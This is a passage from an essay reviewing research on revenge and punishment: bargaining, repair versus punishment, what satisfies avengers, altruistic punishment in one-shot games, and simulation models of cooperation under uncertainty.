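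Krasnow and colleagues conclude that punishment is a form of bargaining, which people use on partners they want to keep. A simpler rule of retaliating once for each offence also explains the pattern well. A student who had not punished the cheat could still get even by cheating him back in the second round, which would earn the student money, whereas punishing cost money. Under this rule, a student who had already punished the cheat would have no reason to retaliate again. Some people may also be more inclined than others both to punish cheats and to reward trust. A stronger test would have the computer randomly choose which students could punish, then compare how often the two groups cooperated.

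The experiments also did not vary the length of the relationship. Every pair had one more round, in which the partner could not cheat the student again. Students who punished in order to bargain were therefore following a habit or impulse that would make more sense in a longer relationship.

### Cheats who move away

In *Altruistic punishing and helping differ in sensitivity to relatedness, friendship, and future interactions*, O'Gorman, Wilson and Miller directly varied the chance of meeting again. They asked 470 students to imagine belonging to an investment club in which each member had put in $1,000 and one had then taken $2,160 more than his share. In some versions, everyone still lived in the same town and would probably meet again. In others, the cheat had moved away, or the participant had moved away but the other members would still meet the cheat. The versions also varied whether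 the members were cousins, friends or strangers.

On average, the students rated their anger at 7.4 out of 9 and their desire to punish the cheat at 6.1. They said they would pay an average of $421 to punish him. None of these answers differed significantly across the nine versions.

O'Gorman and colleagues were surprised and ran a second experiment with 406 students and a theft of only $200. Again, the chance of meeting the cheat made no significant difference to the desire to punish him. Other participants read instead about a club member who had been counting on a profit to pay emergency medical bills. These students rated their willingness to help a stranger at 7.1 if they would probably meet him again and 4.8 if they would not. For a cousin, the ratings were 7.3 and 7.1. (The amounts of money they offered did not depend significantly on future meetings.)

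This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people adjust revenge to the length of the relationship, but there are reasons to doubt it. The most common anger rating in the first experiment was the maximum, which left little room for an increase, and the amounts that students would pay to punish varied so widely that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Two effects of a shared future might also have canceled out, because a cheat who stays in town can steal again, which is a reason to punish, but can also take revenge, which is a reason not to. They would have had to cancel out for both cousins and strangers, though, which is unlikely if a cousin is worth more as a partner. Students also wanted to punish cousins about as much as strangers, so the experiments don't support the idea that a valuable relationship restrains revenge.

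O'Gorman and colleagues consider the mismatch hypothesis as one explanation. If our ancestors had almost no one-time dealings, natural selection would not have favored punishing differently in such cases. Revenge could then have evolved to deter without depending on whether the parties expect to meet again. But the students did respond to this cue when deciding whether to help, so the hypothesis would also have to explain why natural selection affected helping and punishing differently.

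### Repair as an alternative to punishment

The students in the investment club were asked how much they wanted to punish, but not whether they would rather make peace. In *To punish or repair?*, Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2012) argue that people make two separate decisions after an offence. The seriousness of the offence determines how strongly they react, and the offender's association value, meaning his expected worth as a future associate, determines whether they try to punish him or repair relations.

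In their view, punishment raises only the offender's monitored welfare tradeoff ratio, while repair can raise the intrinsic one. But repair is worth attempting mainly when the offender can change and has something to offer.

Petersen and colleagues gave 4,116 Danish students, aged 15 to 21, descriptions of a robbery, an act of vandalism and a rape. The students rated each crime and criminal and said what sanction they preferred. The table shows how far their preferences shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the lowest and highest ratings.

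| Crime | Rating | Preference for repair over punishment | Preferred severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Association value | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| | Seriousness | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.39 |
| Vandalism | Association value | +0.27 | −0.10 |
| | Seriousness | −0.14 | +0.20 |
| Rape | Association value | +0.29 | −0.09 |
| | Seriousness | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.54 |

In the vandalism case, half of the students read that the vandal had committed three similar crimes before, and the other half read that he had no record. The record reduced his average association value from 0.81 to 0.23 but barely changed how serious the crime seemed. It also made students less inclined toward repair, and his lower association value accounted for almost all of that change.

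These results suggest that expectations about an offender affect the kind of response people want more than its severity. An experiment that measures only severity could therefore miss much of the effect of expecting to meet again. The small effect on severity also fits poorly with the idea that punishment is tuned to deter. Petersen and colleagues point out that someone likely to offend again should need a harsher penalty to deter him, yet students wanted only slightly harsher penalties for such criminals.

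In the Danish study, though, association value was the student's estimate of how unlikely the criminal was to offend again, which measures the risk of further exploitation rather than the value of the relationship. In a second study, 138 American students judged whether a man who had committed battery with a knife could become a productive member of society. Those who thought he could were more likely to choose rehabilitation over prison. The estimated effect was large, but the sample was small and the result was significant only on a one-sided test.

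None of these students was the victim, and they were choosing what the state should do with a stranger. Petersen and colleagues think people judge such cases as if the criminal lived in their own small community. A simpler explanation is that rehabilitation seems most sensible for criminals who are likely to respond to it. Anyone who wants less crime could reach that conclusion without imagining that they would have to deal with the criminal again.

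Evidence from actual relationships is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Petersen and colleagues cite an anthropological review by Fry, who concluded that people across cultures are most likely to reconcile when a relationship is important and hard to replace. They also cite studies in which children reconciled more often with friends than with acquaintances. Studies of other primates have linked reconciliation to the value of the relationship, but Petersen and colleagues advise caution about those data.

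Friendship alone is a poor test of whether relationship value restrains revenge, because people may also expect a friend to be less likely to harm them again. In McCullough and colleagues' model, forgiveness depends on people's estimates of both the relationship's value and the risk of further harm. If relationship value has its own effect, people should be more forgiving of a useful partner than of a useless one even when both are equally likely to offend again.

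The experiments with real money suggest that people punish each offence somewhat more harshly when they will go on dealing with the offender, at least if punishing costs little and he can't easily hit back. Over a long relationship they may punish less in total, because the threat of punishment prevents many offences. When the offender seems likely to reform and has something to offer, people probably try to repair the relationship instead of punishing him, but the best evidence for this comes from opinions about criminals rather than from victims. Victims have reason to retaliate less against an offender who is likely to strike back or whose work they depend on, even if he may offend again.

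## When revenge satisfies the avenger

If revenge serves a purpose, the desire for it should fade once the avenger has achieved that purpose. What satisfies avengers is therefore a clue to what revenge is for. The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues have tested two hypotheses. According to the comparative suffering hypothesis, victims are satisfied when they see the offender suffer, even through bad luck. According to the understanding hypothesis, they are satisfied only if the offender understands the revenge as a response to what he did.

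Specific deterrence works only if the offender understands why he was punished, so it favors the understanding hypothesis. General deterrence doesn't require this, because onlookers can learn from a punishment that the offender misunderstands.

### Bad luck, revenge and understanding

*What makes revenge sweet* (Gollwitzer and Denzler, 2009) tested both hypotheses in one experiment. The offender suffered either through the participant's revenge or through fate, and then either signaled that he understood why or did not.

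Gollwitzer and Denzler measured how easily participants recognized words related to aggression, instead of asking them how satisfied they were. In a lexical decision task, a person sees strings of letters and decides as fast as possible whether each one is a word. *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression* (Denzler et al., 2008) describes earlier experiments in which an action people intended to perform came to mind more easily than other actions until they had performed it, and less easily afterwards. A victim who still wants revenge should therefore recognize aggressive words quickly, and lose that advantage once revenge has achieved its goal.

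According to In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, participants showed more signs of having achieved their goal when they had chosen revenge and the offender signaled that he understood. Without that signal, revenge did not reduce how easily aggressive thoughts came to mind.

Recognition speed is a useful check on what avengers report about their feelings, because people can't easily adjust it to make themselves look reasonable. But participants chose whether to take revenge, and those who did may already have differed from the others. A person can also stop thinking about aggression without feeling satisfied.

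*What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011) reports three experiments, which *What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) summarises. In the first, 83 students wrote short essays and swapped them for marking with a fictitious partner, whose unfairly harsh mark affected their pay. For some students, the partner then lost money in a lottery, while others could choose to cut the partner's pay themselves. The two groups were equally satisfied, which supports the suffering hypothesis. But avengers tended to be more satisfied if the partner sent a message suggesting that he realised he had been wrong.

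The second experiment left out revenge. A lottery either took course credit from the unfair partner or gave him more. Even without revenge, students were more satisfied with his loss than with his gain, but only if he also wrote that he had got what he deserved.

In the third experiment, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011), participants solved anagrams while a partner supposedly did the same in another room. Each solution earned the pair a raffle ticket for a €25 gift certificate. Most participants proposed an equal split, but the partner claimed almost all the tickets for himself. Every participant could then retaliate by taking tickets away from him. About 60 percent took as many as they could, which left him with far fewer than an equal split would have.

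The avengers could also write to the partner. One avenger apologized for taking tickets away but added that the partner had cared only about himself. The partner's reply either acknowledged that he had lost the tickets because of his selfishness, or showed some indignation and no such understanding. Avengers who received the acknowledgment were much more satisfied than those who received the indignant reply. No other avengers were more satisfied than the participants who had taken no revenge.

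This is good evidence that the offender's response matters, but it doesn't quite establish that avengers want the offender to understand. An indignant reply is a new insult, and it could spoil revenge that would have been satisfying if the partner had said nothing. The comparison with people who took no revenge has the same weakness as in the 2009 experiment, because those who let the partner keep his tickets may have been less angry from the start. If so, unacknowledged revenge could have made the avengers feel better and still left them no more satisfied than the others.

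### Understanding without remorse

An offender can understand why someone punished him and still think he did nothing wrong. *Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) reports three studies of how different kinds of feedback affect victims' satisfaction with punishment. A later paper, *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, says of the first two studies that participants found punishment more satisfying when they heard back from the offender than when they did not, and more satisfying when they learned he had changed for the better than when they learned he had not.

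The later paper also tests whether the prospect of such news makes people punish more. In an online public goods game, participants each had €4 and could spend €1 to take €4 from another member of their group. Some knew they would later learn how much their group members regretted their contributions and how much those members would contribute in a similar game, while the rest knew they would not. Among the 203 participants who understood the rules, those who expected the information did not punish significantly more.

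The result is a reason not to infer too much from satisfaction ratings, since people may enjoy hearing that an offender has reformed even if they don't punish him in order to hear it. However, the punished players knew in both conditions that others had cut their earnings. The experiment therefore tested whether punishers would pay more to find out about the offender's regret. They might still care whether he learns his lesson even if they never hear about it.

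Regret may please victims because it shows that the offender has changed, or because it restores some of the power he took from them. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues (2022), in *Victims need more than power*, tried to separate these explanations in six studies with 2,134 participants. In two studies, people recalled getting back at someone who had treated them unfairly, and in the other four they imagined doing so.

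Fischer and colleagues describe their results in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. In the imagined cases, some participants read that the offender respected them and considered them competent. Independently, some read that he understood he had done wrong and would not do it again. Both messages increased satisfaction and willingness to reconcile, and the message of moral change had the stronger effect. In the recalled cases, people were more satisfied if they had felt strong and respected after their revenge, and if they thought the offender had changed. Only believing the offender had changed was linked to their willingness to reconcile.

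So acknowledgment does more than make the victim feel powerful. But the message of moral change contained both an admission, which would matter to a victim who cares about justice, and a promise, which would matter to one who cares about his own safety. The studies can't show which of the two satisfied the victims. The recalled cases could also have a different explanation, because people who have made up with an offender may remember him as more remorseful than he was.

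### Why revenge often disappoints

Most people expect to enjoy revenge. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) tested whether they do, using a group investment game in which a computer simulated the other players. One simulated player urged everyone to cooperate and then free-rode for the rest of the game. In the first experiment, that player finished with $5.59, while the student participants averaged $2.51.

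Some students could then penalize her, paying 5 cents for every 15 cents they took away. Others never heard that penalties were possible, and a third group only imagined imposing one. A later experiment added students who saw another player penalize her. The table shows average moods on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a better mood.

| | First experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
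| Could punish the free-rider | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Saw another player punish her | not tested | 4.33 |
| Never heard of punishment | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| Imagined punishing her | 4.53 | 4.43 |

Fourteen of the 15 students who could punish in the first experiment did so, as did 11 of 15 in the later one. In both experiments, the group that could punish felt worse than the group that never heard of punishment, by more than a standard deviation. Ten minutes after the first game, the group that could punish was also thinking about the free-rider more (4.33 against 2.67 on a seven-point scale). Carlsmith and colleagues conclude that revenge keeps the avenger thinking about the offender, while people who can't take revenge move on. Few people seem to know this, as students in the later experiment who couldn't punish thought they would have felt better if they could have.

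Three features of the game made revenge unlikely to satisfy. The free-rider never replied, so the punishers had no sign that she understood. She also stayed well ahead, with $4.06 after the average penalty in the first experiment, while the punisher had $2.00. Finally, the students the punishers were compared with had never heard of punishment, so the experiments compare taking revenge with never having thought about it, whereas a real victim chooses between taking revenge and giving it up.

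Other evidence suggests that such bitterness is not typical. Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik's *Sweet or Bitter?* combined 98 samples with 14,238 participants in total. Revenge was correlated with positive feelings (0.19) but had no clear link with negative feelings (0.06, with a margin of error that included zero). It was linked to negative feelings only in studies whose researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The link with positive feelings held in both kinds of study but was small, with revenge accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in how good people felt.

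The pleasure was also brief, stronger during the act than shortly afterwards. This fits a 2004 study, described by the Association for Psychological Science, that imaged the brains of people whose partners had kept money they were supposed to share. The researchers recorded the minute before revenge, while the victims considered whether to punish, and activity rose in the caudate nucleus, a part of the brain that processes rewards. At that stage, Carlsmith's students also expected to enjoy revenge.

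If revenge brings only brief pleasure, that is not evidence against its having a deterrent function. People will retaliate as long as retaliation seems attractive when they are deciding, and the avenger's happiness the next day does not affect how the offender will treat him.

These findings also count against the claim that revenge satisfies only with acknowledgment, at least if satisfaction includes pleasure, because avengers seem to get some pleasure from the act itself. Acknowledgment most clearly affects a different feeling, that justice has been done, and this feeling may be hard to get outside the laboratory. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Stillwell and colleagues (2008) asked people to describe one time they had taken revenge and one time someone had taken revenge on them. People thought their own revenge had restored fairness but that the revenge taken on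 them was excessive. An offender who thinks the payback was excessive is unlikely to acknowledge that he deserved it.

### Whether suffering counts for anything

Seeing the offender suffer does not seem to be enough to satisfy victims. In Carlsmith's later experiment, victims who saw someone else punish the offender were in no better a mood than those who saw no punishment. Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik likewise found that revenge was pleasant when people took it or imagined it but not when they observed it. A WashU article, *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms*, describes slightly more positive results. In three experiments with about 200 people each, participants had mixed feelings after reading short news reports, including one about American forces killing Osama bin Laden in retaliation for the September 11 attacks. But most participants were presumably not direct victims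 of the events they read about.

Research on crime victims is also inconclusive. The review *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes* covers three studies of whether victims felt less vengeful when offenders received harsher sentences. Two found that they did, but in one the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The third found no link several years after the trial.

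The best evidence that suffering matters comes from *What stops revenge taking?* (Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer, 2020), which compared how severely participants punished an opponent before and after they saw his reaction. Participants reduced the punishment most when he showed pain. Sadness and verbal signs of suffering had no such effect, and an angry reaction did not make participants punish more than a calm one.

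The understanding hypothesis does not explain why participants eased off, because an opponent in pain has not admitted anything. A simple wish to see him suffer doesn't explain it well either, because sadness is also suffering. Pain may have shown participants that the punishment was strong enough to affect him. An avenger who wants to deter needs to know this, since an offender who barely notices the punishment will not fear the next one. But pity would explain the result just as well, and participants may have doubted displays of sadness because they are easier to fake.

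### Apology as a substitute for revenge

If what victims want is a change in the offender, they should be satisfied when he changes, even without punishment. The early experiments could not test this properly, because a partner who had not been punished could not acknowledge that he deserved the punishment. *Not revenge, but change is sweet* (Hechler and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies, with 824 participants in total, that varied punishment and the offender's change independently. Victims felt more strongly that justice had been done when the offender had changed, and punishing him neither strengthened nor weakened this effect. Punishment made victims feel more powerful in one study, but another study did not confirm this.

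The claim that revenge satisfies only with acknowledgment therefore gives revenge too much credit. What increased the sense of justice in these studies was the offender's change, with or without revenge. Several studies have now found that such a change satisfies victims, while the evidence that revenge adds to this satisfaction is much weaker. (Gollwitzer was an author of most of the studies that found acknowledgment important, but not of this one.)

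Hechler's result is hard to reconcile with pure retribution, because victims who wanted only retribution should be dissatisfied when an offender repents but goes unpunished. It easily fits McCullough and colleagues' model of forgiveness if the victim believes the offender has really changed. But participants who read in an experiment that the offender has changed have less reason to doubt it than someone who receives an apology from a person who has just cheated them.

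Compensation can also take the place of revenge. *Why we don't always punish* reports that victims who received enough money to make up for their loss had little desire to punish. Even when they could both compensate themselves and wipe out the offender's payment, they punished him relatively little. This fits the deterrence account less well, because compensation doesn't teach the offender anything unless he has to pay for it. Victims who wanted above all to deter him should have gone on to punish. They may have cared mainly about the loss, or about how others saw them. In another of the paper's experiments, people judged victims as more trustworthy and altruistic when they chose not to punish.

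### What being understood is for

McCullough, who helped develop the deterrence account, sums it up in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) as "revenge wants deterrence". He hopes that once people understand this, they can design institutions that satisfy the desire by other means. We would expect a desire shaped for deterrence to include wanting the offender to understand. But victims might also want this because they want him to recognize a moral truth, or because he treated them as if they didn't count and they want their standing back.

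The moral explanation has a long history. Jarrett quotes Adam Smith, who thought that revenge often aims to bring the offender back to "a more just sense of what he owes us". Kłusek (2024), in *Status and Moral Education*, describes a modern version, the philosopher Duff's communicative theory, in which punishment is meant to persuade offenders to repent and reform. Some researchers think this theory best captures ordinary people's intuitions.

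Smith's phrase could equally describe a welfare tradeoff ratio, since an offender with a juster sense of what he owes the victim will give more weight to the victim's welfare. The explanations are therefore hard to separate. But in McCullough and colleagues' model, revenge raises only the monitored ratio, while remorse would raise the intrinsic one. If the model is right, frightening the offender should be enough to satisfy the avenger. A strong preference for remorse would suggest that victims want more than revenge can usually force from an offender.

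Some separate evidence supports the status explanation. In Fischer's studies, victims were more satisfied when they heard that the offender respected them, even if he had not reformed. Posten, in *Third-party Punishment Victim Empowerment*, reports five preregistered experiments in which victims felt more powerful after a third party punished the offender, and more so when the whole group did it. The punishment confirmed their standing as members of the group. Orth (2003), in *Punishment Goals of Crime Victims*, found that crime victims' wish for recognition as victims was distinct from their wish for security. The two would be harder to tell apart if people wanted recognition only as a means to safety.

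Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested whether deterrence motivates revenge. They point out that the heroes of revenge stories often take risks to make sure the villain knows why he is about to die, even though knowing can no longer change his behavior. In their experiment with 1,959 participants, people who would otherwise have punished harshly accepted a milder punishment if it let them tell the offender the reason. A desire to improve the offender's future behavior did not explain this preference.

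People therefore want offenders to understand why they are being punished, at least partly for its own sake. This means deterrence can't be their whole motive, but it could still be the evolutionary function of revenge. If explaining a punishment usually made it deter better, natural selection could have favored people who simply wanted to be understood. However, the moral and status explanations predict the same finding.

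Experimenters could separate the explanations by giving victims offenders whose attitudes and future behavior come apart.

| The offender after punishment | If victims want deterrence | If they want moral recognition | If they want status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks he was right, but will never risk it again | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Satisfied if he now respects or fears them |
| Admits he was wrong, but will probably do it again | Dissatisfied | Satisfied | Partly satisfied |
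| Respects the victim, but sees nothing wrong and will do it again | Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | Satisfied |

An offender who is clearly deterred but unrepentant is the most informative case. If avengers are as satisfied with him as with a repentant offender, they can't be seeking moral recognition. For a fair comparison, they must believe that both offenders are equally unlikely to harm them again, even in secret. Otherwise they might prefer the repentant one only because he is safer.

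A second test would vary whether the offender can harm the victim again. If the desire for acknowledgment is tuned to specific deterrence, an admission should satisfy the victim more when it comes from a colleague who is staying than from one who is leaving for good. In the raffle experiment, acknowledgment satisfied people even though nothing suggested that they would deal with the partner again. Defenders of the mismatch hypothesis would expect this result, but it doesn't show whether acknowledgment would have mattered more in a lasting relationship.

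The closest evidence is in a doctoral thesis by Khoury (2014), who studied how victims' power affects their response to an offence. When victims were assured that the offence would not happen again, the powerful ones were less likely to seek revenge, the powerless ones were less likely to hold a grudge, and both were more likely to forgive. The deterrence account predicts this. But Khoury also expected the assurance to work by making victims feel safer and less in need of teaching the offender a lesson, and found no evidence that it worked this way. Victims may respond to a lower risk without being aware of it. Or they may have heard the assurance as an apology, which would also have satisfied a wish for recognition.

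## Punishment of strangers in anonymous one-time encounters

Revenge in one-time encounters is the hardest finding for the deterrence account to explain. Participants in the raffle experiment took revenge on a partner they had no reason to expect to meet again, and people do the same in anonymous one-shot games. In these cases, m and n in the earlier inequality are both zero, so retaliation prevents no future harm to the victim and leaves them worse off, however little they give up to retaliate.

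### Punishing people one will never meet again

Fehr and Gächter ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002, with 240 students. As in their earlier work, they had the students play a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 money units each per round. This time, they regrouped everyone after each round so that no two players met twice, and nobody could find out how another player had behaved in earlier rounds. The students played six rounds in which they could punish each other and six in which they could not. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from its target.

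About 84 percent of the players punished at least once, and about a third did so more than five times in the six rounds. Roughly three-quarters of the punishments came from players who had contributed more than average and fell on players who had contributed less. In the last round with punishment, 78 percent of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, whereas 59 percent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

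The punishment therefore did deter free-riding, but because the players were regrouped, the benefit went to the people in the free-rider's later groups. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and concluded that anger at free-riders was the proximate motive. That conclusion is compatible with almost any account of the anger's ultimate function. The impulse to punish may have evolved to protect the individual or to protect his group.

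### Rejections that hurt only the person who rejects

Some of what looks like punishment in one-time games may not be punishment. In the impunity game, a variant of the ultimatum game, the proposer keeps his share even if the responder rejects the offer, so the responder loses money by rejecting but the proposer doesn't. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the standard game. The rate was similar in a private version, in which the proposer never learned the responder's decision.

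By rejecting, these responders harmed only themselves and made the outcome more unequal, so they were neither taking revenge nor trying to make the outcome more equal. If the same people would also have rejected in the ultimatum game, about half of the rejections there can be explained without a wish to hurt the proposer. Counting every rejection as retaliation would then greatly overstate how often people retaliate against strangers.

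Yamagishi and colleagues attribute the private rejections to emotions that commit a person to refusing unfair treatment. Someone who can't bring himself to accept a bad deal is hard to exploit. But the commitment helps him only if others know about it, and in the private game they can't. This explanation, like the mismatch hypothesis, therefore depends on the emotions having evolved where refusals were usually visible.

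Two later studies disagree about how important such emotions are. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also found rejections in private, but significantly more in public, where concern for reputation could add to the emotion. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, which recorded responders' brain activity and facial muscles, found that rejection fell to a minimum when it could not change what the proposer got, and concluded that people mostly reject in order to change it. Both results are consistent with a minority who reject bad offers regardless, which does not look like deterrence, and a larger group whose behavior does, since they reject when it hurts the proposer or when someone will know.

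### Selection between groups

One explanation for the remaining punishment is strong reciprocity, a willingness to give up resources to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment, even when doing so will never bring a personal gain. On this account, strong reciprocity is real altruism and spread because groups that had it did better than those without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in a group with punishers each gain 20 from cooperating and each punisher loses 1 by punishing, while people in a group without punishers gain only 10. In the first group, those who leave the punishing to others, whom theorists call second-order free-riders, end up with 20, while punishers end up with 19. Over time, the free-riders should displace the punishers, and cooperation should then collapse. But the punishers still do much better than anyone in the other group, so punishment can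 spread if groups with punishers replace other groups faster than punishers decline within their own groups. The punishers' disadvantage also shrinks once most people cooperate, because there is little left to punish.

One group can replace another genetically, by outbreeding or destroying it, or culturally, when people copy the customs of more successful neighbors. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues argue for the cultural version in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) doubt that group selection theories have ever made a distinctive prediction that data then confirmed.

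One fairly distinctive prediction is that people unharmed by an offence should help to punish it, since the group benefits no matter who does the punishing. The evidence for this is weaker than it once seemed. *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, by Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, reports an experiment in which victims punished unfairness but witnesses did not. In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews compared punishment by victims with punishment by outsiders and found that some outsiders did punish out of indignation, but perhaps fewer than earlier studies had suggested.

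This is evidence against the view that people are generally ready to enforce rules at their own expense. It is weaker evidence against cultural group selection, because a culture may teach that revenge should be left to the victim, as many feuding societies did. That custom could still make a group more orderly than its rivals.

### Minds adapted to repeated dealings

The mismatch hypothesis explains this punishment without group selection. Hagen and Hammerstein argued in 2006 that experiments on anonymous games are easy to misread if the players' minds evolved for repeated dealings, and Krasnow and Delton build on that argument. In their view, anonymous one-time encounters are new in evolutionary terms, so how people behave in them is weak evidence of what human psychology evolved to do.

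Fehr and Henrich had already given the best-known reply in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003). People distinguish one-time from repeated play and change their behavior accordingly. In Fehr and Gächter's earlier experiment, players punished each missing token almost twice as heavily in fixed groups as in changing ones. If people can tell that they won't meet someone again, mistaking the encounter for a repeated one is unlikely to explain why they punish him.

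The reply refutes the crudest form of the hypothesis, in which people can't tell a stranger from a neighbor, but not a version in which they can tell the difference and adjust their behavior too little. Without an explanation of why natural selection would have left the adjustment incomplete, though, that version only restates the finding.

### Why it can pay to treat a stranger as a future partner

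Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) give a reason for generosity in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*. Nobody can be certain that an encounter is the only one, and mistaking a one-time encounter for a repeated one does not do the same amount of harm as the opposite mistake.

In the simulations, agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, some only once and others for an unpredictable number of rounds. Each agent sees an imperfect cue about which kind of pair it is in, like the cue a traveler might get from a stranger's accent. It then either defects throughout or plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

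In a simple example, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives his partner 3, and repeated encounters last five rounds on average. Two players who cooperate each gain 2 points per round, or 10 in total. A player who always defects against a tit-for-tat partner gains 3 points in the first round and nothing afterward. A player who defects because he mistakes a repeated encounter for a one-time one therefore ends up 7 points worse off, while one who makes the opposite mistake loses only the 1 point he gives up for an unreturned favor.

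Now take 100 encounters that all look one-time, of which 16 turn out to be repeated. A player who cooperates in all of them loses 84 in the one-time encounters and gains 16 × 7 = 112 in the others, so he ends up 28 ahead of a player who defects in all of them. More generally, if every partner is willing to cooperate, it pays to do so when

p(n − 1)(b − c) > c

where p is the chance that the encounter will be repeated, n is the average number of rounds if it is, b is the benefit that cooperating gives the partner, and c is its cost.

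The table compares this arithmetic with how often the simulated agents evolved to cooperate when they believed an encounter was one-time.

| Chance that the encounter is repeated after all | Average rounds if repeated | Gain from cooperating in 100 such encounters | How often agents evolved to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | +28 | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | +188 | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | +26 | 47% |

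The agents combined the cue optimally with the true frequency of one-time encounters, concluded that they were probably in one, and usually cooperated anyway. In a second set of simulations, Delton and colleagues fixed how the agents acted on their beliefs and let the beliefs evolve instead. The agents came to require very strong evidence that an encounter was one-time. They cooperated in about 60 percent of one-time encounters and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones. Cooperation in one-time encounters failed to evolve mainly where cooperating would not have benefited the agents in repeated encounters either.

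This largely answers Fehr and Henrich. An agent that almost always cooperates when it expects to meet its partner again, and cooperates half the time when it doesn't, is distinguishing the two cases, and it has good reason not to distinguish them more sharply.

The model doesn't fully explain behavior in the laboratory. Participants in a well-run experiment have enough evidence to put the chance of error well below 7 percent. If they put the chance of meeting again at 1 percent, cooperating would benefit them only if relationships lasted more than 51 rounds on average. Delton and colleagues reply that an experimenter's assurance competes with other cues, such as signs that the other players belong to one's own community, and that the belief people report may not be the one that controls their behavior. That may well be true, but then the model's uncertainty explains the behavior only if people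 also give a stranger's written promise less weight than it deserves, which is the mismatch hypothesis.

### How expensive is a bad first impression?

The results also depend on whether an agent can correct its mistake. In the simulations, an agent that defects in the first round defects throughout the relationship. A more flexible player could defect at first, then cooperate once he saw that the encounter was continuing. Against tit-for-tat, he would gain 3 in the first round, lose 1 in the second when his partner retaliated, and gain 2 in each of the next three. His total would be 8, compared with 10 for cooperating from the start, so the mistake would reduce his total by 2 instead of 7. In the 100 encounters above, a player who cooperated with everyone would then end up 52 worse off than the flexible player.

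McNally and Tanner's critique of the model dealt with flexible and forgiving strategies. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) answered that because people can never be sure which encounters are one-time, selection should generally favor generosity wherever cooperation benefits both sides, whether or not the strategies are forgiving. The arithmetic suggests this claim is too general. It holds if people leave a partner who treats them selfishly for someone else, but it may not hold if they give that partner a second chance.

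*An independent replication* (Delton and Krasnow, 2014) describes four sets of simulations from Zefferman's 2014 critique. The first two reproduced Delton and Krasnow's result. The other two used a different mix of strategies, and one-shot cooperation did not evolve. Zefferman concluded that uncertainty is not enough, and that human cooperation also requires cultural selection and a psychology for learning norms.

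Delton and Krasnow reply that in those two cases the best opening move was to defect even in a relationship that was certain to be long. An agent then loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one, so their own model also predicts defection. They add that they assumed reciprocity had already evolved, as leading advocates of cultural selection also do, and were not trying to explain how it first did.

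The defence is sound, but it makes the conclusion conditional. If our ancestors usually lost a good partner by making a selfish first move, natural selection should have made people generous to apparent strangers. Simulations can't show whether our ancestors usually lost partners this way.

*Super-additive cooperation* casts doubt on both repeated interaction and competition between groups as explanations for cooperation in one-time encounters. In its models, people can cooperate to any degree instead of simply cooperating or defecting, and neither mechanism reliably supports such cooperation on its own.

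### Does the argument work for punishment?

All of this concerns generosity. Krasnow and Delton extend the argument to punishment by analogy, saying that anonymous punishment is no more mysterious than anonymous giving, but they do not calculate how harmful each of the two mistakes would be.

Revenge on a stranger can start a fight, while a favor usually requires little sacrifice. A victim can also wait to punish. In the earlier example, a victim lost 8 units by retaliating and reduced the expected harm by 4 at each later meeting. A victim who retaliates at once loses the 8 whether or not he meets the offender again. A victim who waits loses it only if they do meet, but is unprotected at that one meeting. If p is the chance that they will meet again, retaliating at once is better only when 4p is greater than 8(1 − p), which means p must be above two-thirds. A longer relationship doesn't change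 this threshold, because both victims are equally protected at every meeting after that one.

If the punisher loses 1 unit by retaliating instead of 8, retaliating at once is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again is above 20 percent. Delay also has drawbacks, because an offender may not connect a late punishment with what he did, and any onlookers will have gone. So selection could have favored quick and careless retaliation of mild kinds, such as an insult or a refusal to deal, but it should have made people wary of attacking strangers. Laboratory punishment is also mild, since it costs little and usually carries no risk of a counterattack. The error-cost argument may therefore explain why people pay small sums to punish strangers in experiments, but explain much less about violent revenge.

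Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated the evolution of punishment. Their agents played public goods games in groups of 5 to 25, and each had two inherited tendencies, one to cooperate without prompting and one to punish free-riders. Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by only 0.9, so no agent could get ahead of a rival by punishing it. Once punished, an agent cooperated whenever its punisher was in its group.

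In one typical run, groups had five members, each contribution gave every member 0.8, and any two agents could expect about 50 further meetings. A punisher whose target began to contribute would therefore make up his loss within two meetings. The agents evolved to punish about 20 percent of the free-riding they encountered. Since a free-rider faced four other members, the chance that at least one would punish him was 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. Agents in this run cooperated without prompting about 90 percent of the time.

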